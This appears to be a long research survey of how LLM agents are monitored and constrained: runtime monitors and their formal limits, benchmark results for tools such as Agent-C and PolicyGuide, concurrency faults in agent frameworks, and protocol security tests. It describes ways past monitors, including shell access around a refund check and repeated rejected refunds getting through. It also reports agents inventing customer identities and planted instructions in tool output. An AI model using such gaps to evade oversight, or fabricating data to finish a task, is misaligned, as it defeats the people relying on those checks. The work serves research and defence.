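Suppose the shop routes every payment through a monitor that keeps a count for each order. When an agent asks to pay, the monitor checks the count and acts on it in one indivisible step. If the count is 0, it sets the count to 1 and forwards the payment. Otherwise it rejects the call. The monitor observes only the execution in progress, not the other 19, but it would apply the same check in any of them, so AG(payments ≤ 1) holds for any number of agents and any model output.

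Like the orchestrator that could reject payments, the monitor can't make an agent pay. If the monitor counts attempted payments and the payment service fails, the customer gets nothing and the monitor rejects every retry. If it counts only confirmed payments, a lost confirmation lets a second payment through, unless the payment service rejects duplicates.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which requirements such monitors can enforce. The monitors in the paper watch a system's steps and terminate it when the next step would violate the policy. Three facts limit them:

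- A monitor judges each execution alone, so the policy must have the form "every execution σ satisfies P".
- The system may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it. If a finite execution τ violates P, every continuation τσ must violate it too.
- A monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every execution that violates P must have a finite beginning that already does.

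Together, these conditions make P a safety property. No monitor of this kind can enforce a liveness property. Schneider gives an example similar to the refund example. After a customer pays, a monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but the seller can still halt without delivering it.

A monitor cannot enforce one-path claims either, but for a different reason. Whether EF(refunded) holds depends on executions that the monitor never observes, and each call it rejects may remove the only executions that led to a refund. It also cannot enforce the privacy requirements that compare several runs, because they too depend on executions it does not observe, although it can enforce a stricter safety rule that implies them.

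Some safety properties are unenforceable too. For example, a monitor can't enforce "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider's result also assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the monitor can stop it, and that the system can't tamper with the monitor's memory. If an agent can also reach the payment service through a shell command, a monitor on the refund tool can't guarantee that every unsafe refund is blocked.

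A monitor that can suppress or insert actions can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the system. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) modelled such monitors as edit automata in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves executions that already obey the policy essentially unchanged. Edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. For example, a monitor could ensure that every payment is eventually recorded by holding each payment until the agent also asks to write the record, then releasing both. If the agent never asks, the payment never goes out. Holding calls back is awkward with tool-using agents because they usually wait for the result of one call before making the next.

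The fallback code that pays an order once both agents have stopped is an inserted action of this kind. It needs a definite point at which to run and a payment service that accepts the call.

### AgentSpec's triggers and checks

A monitor that rejects every payment also enforces AG(payments ≤ 1), so experiments have to report completed work alongside violations. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, did both for a small language in which developers write monitor rules. Each rule has three main parts:

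- The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to transfer money, a change in the environment or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no functions of the user's request and the run so far.
- The enforcement is what the monitor does if all the predicates are true.

In one rule, the trigger is a transfer, the predicate is "the recipient is not a family member", and the enforcement is to ask the user to confirm.

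The language offers four enforcements, and their guarantees differ. "Stop" ends the run, as in Schneider's model. "User inspection" leaves the decision to a person. "Invoke action" inserts a predefined action, such as increasing a car's following distance. "Self-examination" reports the violation to the language model and prompts it for another action, so the outcome depends on the model. ProbGuard, described earlier, intervenes in similar ways but bases its decision on a predicted probability.

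Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some hazard categories. With them it carried out none, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system with the rules obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had broken the law without them.

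The third test gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instruction, 30 of each. The counts in the published table add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333. Many of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks nobody has described.

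### How Agent-C constrains the next call

Many policies concern the order of calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C for such rules. One rule lets an agent look up an order only if it has already called the tool that finds a user by email, that call succeeded, and the user it found owns the order. Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

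1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order, through read-only functions supplied by the tool's developers.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace τ of earlier calls and translates the trace and the rules Ψ into first-order logic.
4. Z3, the constraint solver, checks whether τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, meaning that some continuation of the trace obeys all the rules.
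5. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model generates another.
6. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the model's context and runs nothing.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the rejected call and make the same choice less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewinding completed 42.1% of tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and used 40% fewer output tokens.

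The language also has "after" rules, such as "after opening a file, close it". While a run continues, the agent could still close the file, so the solver finds a valid continuation and Agent-C rejects nothing. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status but doesn't close the file itself. The main theorem therefore guarantees compliance only for runs that end with the safe status.

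Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. A program compares the final database with the correct one. They also tested AgentSpec, for which they wrote the rules themselves, and DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking the policy:

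| Model and domain | No monitor | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3 | 7.2 | 29.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 9.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 17.0 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | not tested | not tested | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | not tested | not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | not tested | not tested | 43.5 |

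Every Agent-C run followed the policy. Since Agent-C refuses any call that breaks its rules, this mostly confirms that the enforcement works as designed. The gain in completed tasks is more informative. It was large for the small models, which often broke the policy without Agent-C, and only a few points for the commercial models.

In 17 additional retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29.4% of runs without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor raised the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

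### The Verifier Tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report far worse results on the same benchmark. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in three designs, for 2,970 runs:

- In the direct design, the model calls tools with no review.
- In Triad, the same model plans, proposes an action and then reviews the proposal.
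- Triad-Safety adds explicit policy rules to the reviewer's instructions.

If the reviewer rejects an action, the model tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway.

A run that ends with a correct database is a safe success if the agent committed no violations along the way, and an unsafe success if it did. Violations include changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without confirmation, and using an identifier the agent made up.

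| Model and domain | Design | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failure | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Direct | 0.0% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 32,500 |
| | Triad | 0.7% | 24.7% | 74.7% | 86,300 |
| | Triad-Safety | 0.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 90,100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Direct | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 32,100 |
| | Triad | 0.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 82,000 |
| | Triad-Safety | 0.6% | 20.9% | 78.5% | 83,300 |
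| GLM-4-9B, airline | Direct | 0.7% | 28.0% | 71.3% | 58,300 |
| | Triad | 5.3% | 20.7% | 74.0% | 130,200 |
| | Triad-Safety | 4.7% | 20.7% | 74.7% | 128,700 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Direct | 2.6% | 2.3% | 95.1% | 52,900 |
| | Triad | 4.4% | 1.2% | 94.5% | 114,300 |
| | Triad-Safety | 2.9% | 2.6% | 94.5% | 107,700 |

The paper's abstract reports that mediation can intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but that safe success stays below 5% in most settings. The 94.1% comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The data don't show a trade-off between blocking and safe success. Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 rows, including all four without a reviewer, so blocking didn't cause the low rate. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the reviewer raised safe success from 0.7% to about 5%.

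The reviewer stopped 94% of bad proposals, which is also puzzling because 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained a made-up identifier. A likely explanation is that the reviewer's instructions require it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. In one run without a reviewer, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The test environment returned an account, and the run ended with the correct database. A reviewer following those instructions would have had to approve the search.

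Sah and colleagues say safe success is low because agents can't find a compliant alternative after a rejection. They report recovery rates from almost zero to 21%, but the retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B is based on only three safety rejections. The rule that accepts a proposal after three rejections doesn't explain the low safe success, since it applied in only 28 runs and counting those runs as failures would have changed one result. The limit on conversation length doesn't explain it either. Raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 added 2 percentage points to GPT-OSS-20B's overall success in retail, and raising it to 80 added nothing more.

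The "tax" in the title is the extra computation, as each run uses 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Part of this increase comes from a planning step that both Triad designs also add.

### Fixed checks that raised success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used ordinary code to check tool calls in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

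Their four checks, or gates, read the proposed call and the database before any change takes effect. One blocks cancellations that violate the policy, one checks baggage charges, one forbids changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before writing to it. A gate that rejects a call returns the reason to the agent.

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

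Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. All 161 of its rejections were correct, meaning that the reference solution also avoided the blocked call. The baggage gate was correct in only 2 of its 42 rejections, which shows that a deterministic check can be consistently wrong.

The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance, and an error in one gate explains most of the drop. The gates also can't make an agent recover from a rejection. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed the task all five times. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on a fixed set of tasks, so a test on unseen tasks would be stronger evidence.

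### Guiding the whole workflow

A rejection can be enough for success if the right outcome is to change nothing. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, separate the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench into 24 in which the agent must refuse a forbidden change and 26 in which it must complete a permitted one. They ran GPT-5.4 four times on each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded all four times:

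| System | Must refuse | Must complete | All airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 75.0 | 19.2 | 46.0 |
| ToolGuard (fixed code checks each call) | 87.5 | 19.2 | 52.0 |
| PolicyGuard (a model checks each change) | 100.0 | 19.2 | 58.0 |
| PolicyGuide | 91.7 | 34.6 | 62.0 |

The two monitors that only check calls improved refusals but had no effect on permitted changes, as one would expect from Schneider's result, since blocking bad actions doesn't produce good ones. PolicyGuide also guides the agent. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of required steps. After each customer message, a verifier, also a language model, finds where each open request stands in the graph. It moves past every step for which the conversation or a tool result provides evidence, then tells the agent what to do at the first remaining step.

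The difference was largest on telecom tasks, where the rate of success in all four runs rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. PolicyGuard reached only 20.2%. Telecom support often consists of asking customers to change settings on their own phones and checking the result, so the agent may never make a call that a monitor could block. On retail tasks, the rate rose by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

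Both the graph and the separate verifier contributed to PolicyGuide's success rate. PolicyGuide succeeded in all four attempts on 67.5% of 40 telecom tasks. This fell to 35.0% when the verifier had the plain policy instead of the graph, and to 32.5% when the agent had the graph but no verifier. The guidance cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task and made conversations take more than five times as long.

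Kang and colleagues also prove when a monitor can keep an agent on a valid path through a workflow. A partial run is valid if some continuation completes it correctly. A first deviation is an agent's action that turns a valid partial run into an invalid one. An ideal monitor whose rejections are binding keeps every run valid if and only if it checks before every possible first deviation. A monitor that checks only payments fails this condition if the policy also forbids, for example, telling a customer to restart a phone before diagnosing the fault.

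The tested version of PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its verifier is a language model that can misjudge a step, and most of its messages are advice. It blocks the first unauthorised change after a customer's message, then lets further ones through until the customer writes again. An agent that immediately repeats a rejected refund can therefore complete it. In 20 airline tasks with manipulative customers, attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20.0% with no monitor.

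### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how they judge calls, what they do when a check fails, and what they count as success:

| Monitor | What judges a call | When the monitor gives way | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | A solver applying formal rules | Never; an unapproved call doesn't run | Correct database and no violation |
| Triad-Safety | The same small model that acts | After three rejections in a turn | Correct database, with and without violations |
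| The four gates | Code that reads the database | If the gate's own code crashes | Correct database |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 with a workflow graph | After one rejection per customer message | Correct database and required statements |

Different definitions of success explain only part of the disagreement. When success is measured by the final database alone, Triad-Safety raised GPT-OSS-20B's airline score from 22.7% to 23.3%, while the gates added 12.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A more plausible cause is the quality of the check that decides whether to block a call. The cancellation gate read the booking itself, so a customer's lies about the booking couldn't affect its decision. The Triad-Safety reviewer was the same model that had just proposed the action, and its instructions exempted searches, which could let in made-up identities.

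Agent-C is the closest comparison, because it ran on the same 115 retail tasks with a model of similar size. Qwen3-8B with Agent-C completed 42.1% of them without a violation, compared with 2.9% for GLM-4-9B with Triad-Safety. The monitor doesn't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-8B reached 11.3% even when unguarded, the two studies define violations differently, and the simulated customers were Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one study and a 7-billion-parameter model in the other. No experiment has yet varied the judge while holding the agent, the customers and the scoring fixed.

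None of these benchmarks has two agents changing the same order at once, so none tests the race in the refund example. Agent-C's guarantee explicitly assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If agents A and B each have their own copy of Agent-C, both copies can approve a payment, and so could two copies of VeriGuard's policy function. The gates have the same weakness if another agent can act between the check and the call. The shop's counting monitor avoids this problem only if all the agents share one count, the way TraceFix's agents share locks.

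## Concurrency and protocol faults reproduced in deployed agent software

Some evidence about such races comes from case reports, in which someone makes released software fail and publishes how. A single reproduced failure refutes an all-path claim about that version of the software. It is also stronger evidence than a counterexample found in a model, because the real system may be unable to execute that counterexample. But it does not show how often the software fails, because whoever reproduces a fault chooses conditions that cause it.

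### Read, generate, write

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies agents that share a memory and a list of available tools. The memory consists of cells, such as the status of an order. In each operation, the agent reads some cells and the tool list, the language model generates a decision, and the agent writes its results to the memory in one indivisible step. Generation takes seconds to minutes, during which other agents can change the cells.

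Khan formalises four anomalies in this model:

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a cell after this agent reads it and before this agent writes | An agent drafts a flight booking for 14 June while the customer moves the trip to 21 June |
| Causal cascade | An operation survives although it used the result of a cancelled one | A planner's plan is withdrawn, but the work based on it stays |
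| Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in a different order from the one the agent issued | The email "your refund has arrived" goes out before the payment |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between the agent's reading the list and calling it | The shop retires a refund tool while an agent is drafting the call |

The exact condition for stale generation involves an operation i by one agent and an operation j by another, where i reads a cell that j writes:

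read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. The bad refund run in the first section meets this condition. B reads "owed" at step 2, A writes "refunded" at step 4, and B writes at step 6.

For each anomaly, TLC found an execution that exhibits it, using at most two agents, two cells and four operations. The same anomalies can occur in larger systems, because any extra agents could do nothing. However, finding no anomaly in a small model would not rule one out in a larger system.

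### Lost updates in deer-flow and Letta

Khan also reproduced faults in released software. The first is in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. According to a bug report from May 2026, its to-do list is visible while the agents work but disappears when the run ends. Deer-flow uses LangGraph, which by default replaces the value of a shared field with each new one. A later step sent a partial update with nothing in the to-do field, which overwrote the list.

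Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, with fixed steps in place of a language model. Two to-dos disappeared without an error message. Both remained when Khan added deer-flow's own reducer, a function that merges each update into the existing value. The loss doesn't depend on timing, because the second step runs after the first, and Khan does not count it as a stale generation. The reducer then conflicted with another component that declared the same field with a different type, and removing the reducer brings the original fault back.

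LangGraph raises an error when two parallel steps write to the same field and no reducer is set. Khan found that error mentioned in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects. This count misses writes lost without an error, because they leave no message to search for.

Letta, a platform in which several agents can share a block of memory, has a similar fault, and its documentation warns about it. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents to each add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Later writes replaced 18 of the 24 additions.

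### Tool calls out of order in LangGraph

A model can request several tool calls in one turn. LangGraph's standard component for running them, ToolNode, starts them all together, so they take effect in whatever order they finish. Khan gave three models five tools for launching an online service, which only make sense in sequence, from creating a database to opening the service to users. When the last call finished first, the simulated service opened before its database existed.

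| Model | Turns with several calls at once | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none |

The order of the requests came from real models, but Khan simulated the tools and their delays. Equal delays produced no reordering, so 22 out of 30 is not a rate for real deployments. The experiment does show that ToolNode can reorder effects when a model behaves normally. A team that tested only with Claude Haiku would have seen no reordering and could have encountered the fault after changing models.

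Reading the conversation would not have revealed the reordering either, because in all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode listed the results in the order of the requests, even when the effects had occurred in another order. Running the calls one at a time removed the reordering in all 33 turns.

Khan found no deployed framework in which one agent's stale read persists through a long generation. Letta, for example, gives each agent the current memory before every model call. Khan also modelled a shared workspace on a public LangGraph pattern and ran it on AutoGen, where the anomaly appeared between agents in 89 of 100 sessions. It did not appear in 500 sessions of five scenarios without shared, changeable data.

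### What the 274 proof obligations establish

Khan arranges the protections in levels, each of which keeps those below it:

| Level | Newly prevents | Method | Evidence beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | none | unprotected runs for comparison |
| 1 | stale generation | locks, or a check before writing | ran with live agents |
| 2 | causal cascade | cancelling whatever depended on a cancelled operation | live sessions replayed through the program |
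| 3 | tool-effect reordering | releasing effects in the order issued | artificial schedules only |
| 4 | phantom tool | keeping the tool definition the agent read | artificial schedules only |

The programs are Khan's own reference implementations, and no company is known to use them. The fix for ToolNode applies the level 3 rule, but the verified level 3 program has not run with live agents. At level 2, a supervising model withdrew the plan in 120 of 600 sessions. Work based on the withdrawn plan survived in all 120 without the protection and in none with it. The program cancels such work by design, so the result mainly confirms that the code does what the theorem describes. These cancellations discarded the work of one session in five.

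A proof obligation is a statement that a verifier must establish before it accepts a theorem. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, accepted all 274, which support three kinds of result:

- The detectors find an anomaly in a complete log exactly when the log contains one. The exception is the causal cascade, for which the detector can also flag harmless reads of values that no logged operation wrote.
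- No reachable state of the models for levels 1 to 4 contains the anomalies that the level excludes. This is an all-path guarantee.
- The programs for level 1 follow their models, and so does a program for level 2. Khan verified the small programs for levels 3 and 4 directly.

The proofs assume that Verus, its solver and its standard library are correct. They also make two assumptions about how text identifiers map to numbers and three about the locks that synchronize the program's threads. They don't establish liveness, so an agent could still wait forever. They also don't verify deer-flow or LangGraph as a whole, although a small part of the proof covers a model of LangGraph's shared fields and shows that an additive reducer loses no update.

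### What prevention costs

Khan compared locking with snapshot isolation, which lets agents work without waiting and checks before a write whether anything they read has changed. If it has, the system aborts the operation and the agent has to generate again. The three test workloads were designed so that stale generation would be common in some and rare in others. With GPT-4o and no protection, it occurred in every editing session, no planning session and 33% of triage sessions, in which agents sort and resolve support tickets. Locking eliminated it. Snapshot isolation left it in 3% of triage sessions, because the version tested checks only operations that write, and some agents passed on what they had read without writing. A stricter version also checks operations that only read, and only that version has an unconditional proof.

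Locking made triage sessions about 1.6 times as expensive with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little or nothing on the other workloads. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on planning, and this showed up only when Khan compared matched pairs of sessions. The experiment triggered aborts at random with a chosen probability of 5%, so the 8% would change with that setting. A separate test with heavy competition for the same cells gives a more useful rule:

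extra tokens ≈ 108% × share of attempts aborted

If half the attempts fail, the agents use about 54% more tokens. The low figures also don't count some lost work. In the editing workload, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

Isolating agents from one another can improve their performance. *Position* cites a coding study in which agents with separate copies of a project scored 63.3%, agents sharing one copy scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%.

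Of the two methods, only locking would prevent the second refund payment. Snapshot isolation checks for conflicts at the final write, after both payments have gone out.

### The determinism assumption

Khan treats a model's output as a function of the values it read and the tools visible to it. Real models violate this assumption, often even at temperature zero. The proofs still hold because they allow the model to write any value and concern only what is recorded in the log.

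The step from "the agent used an old value" to "the old value affected the result" relies on the assumption that the model's output depends only on its input. If that holds, an engineer can repeat the model call with the current value and see whether the decision changes. If the model samples, the decision may change by chance, so the old value's effect is a matter of probability. The detector then only screens for possible harm, and a clean log doesn't mean that another run would be clean.

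Khan repeated such calls and found that the effect of the current value depended on the agent's job. It changed a reviewer's decision in all 43 cases and an engineer's in 18 of 33. In 100 cases, it never changed the output of an editor that wrote its text without relying on what it had read.

### Deterministic replay

Some production software satisfies the assumption by recording the model's replies instead of controlling the model. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal, which resume long tasks after a crash, log the result of each external step and reuse it when they rerun the task, so the model's reply becomes a fixed input.

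*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a faithful replay:

1. The task, code and settings stay the same.
2. The orchestrator's own steps are deterministic.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. Before reusing a recorded result, the replay checks that the request and its position in the run match the log.

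The second condition is easy to break, for instance with code that reads the clock. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that fails when this happens and identifies the event responsible, and a permissive mode that allows it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) requires an explicit rule for calls that the log doesn't contain. Calling the live model again is possible but less exact, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how often the actions match instead of assuming they will.

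With a complete log, the shop could replay a double refund repeatedly without paying anyone, because the payment service's replies would come from the log. Engineers could use these replays to test a diagnosis.

### Checking protocol specifications against real software

Two related studies look for faults in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) checked five protocols against 11 security principles. It reported 33 violations in the specifications and 42 tests on real software, but withheld many details until the maintainers could respond. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 80 tests. The papers share lead authors and most of their method, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

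The protocols are MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. In both studies, the researchers extract rules from the specification and record whether each is mandatory, recommended or missing. Software turns the rules into a TLA+ model, and TLC searches the model separately for violations of each principle. Where possible, an adapter then runs the violating steps on the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers build on. For a missing feature, they inspect the code to confirm its absence.

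The later study's results are:

| Principle | Protocols that fail, of those checked | Failures confirmed in software |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials stop working when a session ends | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| Sensitive actions need explicit consent | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| Every operation leaves an audit record | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| Errors lead to refusal, not permission | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Outside content cannot act as instructions | 3 of 3 | 1 |
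| Security survives connection to another protocol | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Delegated rights cannot grow | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Claimed capabilities are verifiable | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Identities are verifiable | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Sessions have a complete life cycle | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Messages are well formed | 1 of 5 | 0 |

That makes 35 failures, and the software tests confirmed 12 of them. The paper's separate summary of its tests lists 20 as confirmed, so 12 is the more cautious figure.

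Most of the failures are omissions, and the researchers classify them that way. For example, the audit principle requires at least as many audit records as messages, so any protocol that makes logging optional fails it, even though an organisation using that protocol could still keep complete logs. A clearer fault appears in MCP software. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the reference SDK did no sanitising, and three official servers passed every planted test instruction through unchanged. These tests don't show whether an agent would have obeyed the instructions.

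TLC searched only small models, with a few agents and at most 12 operations, so a pass doesn't cover larger systems.

### Why protocols fail together

Both studies also joined protocols through a bridge, software that passes information between them. Zheng and Zhang built five such models, and 20 of the 21 properties failed. In the later study's eight models, 30 of 43 properties failed. Only nine of the 80 software tests involved joined protocols, and they covered two combinations, so most of these failures have been shown only in models.

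A proof about one protocol covers only the executions of that protocol's model. Joining two protocols creates new executions, in which the output of one becomes a trusted input of the other. Suppose the shop's payment protocol requires a manager's approval for large refunds, but the protocol that passes tasks between agents has no field for approval. The bridge between them must either ask the manager or treat every task as approved. If it treats every task as approved, a large refund can go out without the manager's approval and without breaking either protocol's rules.

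Zheng and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in two of the pairs. In other pairs, an intermediary hid where content or permissions came from. Verifying identities didn't solve the problem, since a correctly identified agent can still pass on harmful content or exceed its rights.

The studies' main example is weaker evidence that sound protocols become unsafe together, because both of its protocols are already flawed. MCP fails to keep outside content from acting as instructions, and A2A fails to limit delegated rights. When a bridge connects them, the first weakness can trigger the second, and the bridge's actions may appear in neither protocol's audit trail. Fixing either protocol might prevent this failure, but no specification makes anyone responsible for the bridge. Across four protocols, the researchers found only one security control that a specification assigned and an SDK enforced: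 the identity check in the Agent Network Protocol.

### The MAST taxonomy and its gaps

A different approach is to collect failed runs and classify them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely read 150 traces to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Annotators agreed well on these traces (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The paper's dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

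None of MAST's 14 failure modes corresponds to Khan's anomalies. *Position* argues that many of these failures are concurrency faults, and that stale reads and inconsistent data cause the 36.9% that MAST classes as misalignment between agents. Khan tested part of this idea by running the stale-generation detector on the public traces. Khan could convert 600 of the 1,242 traces to the right format, and the detector found no cases in them, which puts the rate in such traces below 0.61% with 95% confidence.

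This result is evidence against the broad claim in *Position*, but it isn't conclusive. More than half of the traces are missing, and *Position* also counts agents that act on outdated messages, which a detector for shared cells may miss. Few of the converted traces had agents reading and then writing shared data. This is probably because current systems, according to *CoAgent*, usually run one agent at a time, give agents separate data to change, or let each work on its own copy and merge the copies afterwards. Finding zero is therefore weak evidence about systems whose agents share changeable data. Transcripts can also hide concurrency faults, as the correctly ordered results from ToolNode did.

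A MAST label doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to other agents and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Finding rare faults also takes large samples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of the labels on average, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one.

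## Whether the specification and the model match the real system

A proof that no execution pays a customer twice shows that a model satisfies a formula. It protects the shop only if the formula expresses what the shop intended and the model includes everything the agents can do. The proof doesn't establish either condition, so each needs separate evidence.

### A review of 38 studies

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and found 71 distinct records. One reviewer removed 24 after reading titles and abstracts and 9 more after reading the full papers, leaving 38 studies. Fifteen of these check an agent's plan before it runs, 8 check during the run and 6 afterwards. Thirteen are based on temporal logic, 9 rely on informal methods such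 as a language model's judgement, and only one uses probabilities.

The selection of studies has gaps. In September, three of the authors repeated the searches and screened the 37 resulting records. They agreed well with one another (κ = 0.81), but only 13 of the original 38 studies reappeared. All three also accepted ten papers that the first search had missed, including Koohestani's AgentGuard.

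Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims on GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use for the certainty of evidence. They rated two "moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that over 90% of the LTL formulas language models write are grammatically valid. They rated the other seven "very low", meaning that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the compliance rates of Agent-C and AgentSpec, ProbGuard's warning times and the Verifier Tax result. The low rates of safe success in the Verifier Tax result also occurred without a reviewer.

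The ratings are, if anything, generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high", whereas GRADE's rules start observational studies at "low". The ratings apply to measured figures, not to theorems. More studies could change the estimate of how much work agents complete under Agent-C, but they would not change the guarantee that follows from its design.

### Where the 24.8% figure comes from

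The review calls specification the field's bottleneck. Its main evidence is that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) were semantically correct. PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file contains the rules, such as what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

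Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) reported both percentages in *Planetarium*, and each is the score of a different model. They gave the models the domain file and asked for the problem file, in three simple domains such as stacking blocks. To mark an answer, their software turned it into a graph of objects and facts, added every fact that the goal implied, and compared the result with the correct file's graph, allowing for renamed objects.

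Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases. A planner could solve 94.4% of the tasks, but only 24.8% were the intended tasks. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after training on the benchmark's own data. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domain file did not use. This is a mistake in applying the supplied rules rather than in understanding the English, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored it.

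GPT-4o and Gemma 2 both came out in 2024. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems per run, with up to two repairs after the first attempt. The table gives the percentage of correct translations:

| Model | First attempt, no example | After repairs, no example | First attempt, one example | After repairs, one example |
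|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.3 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
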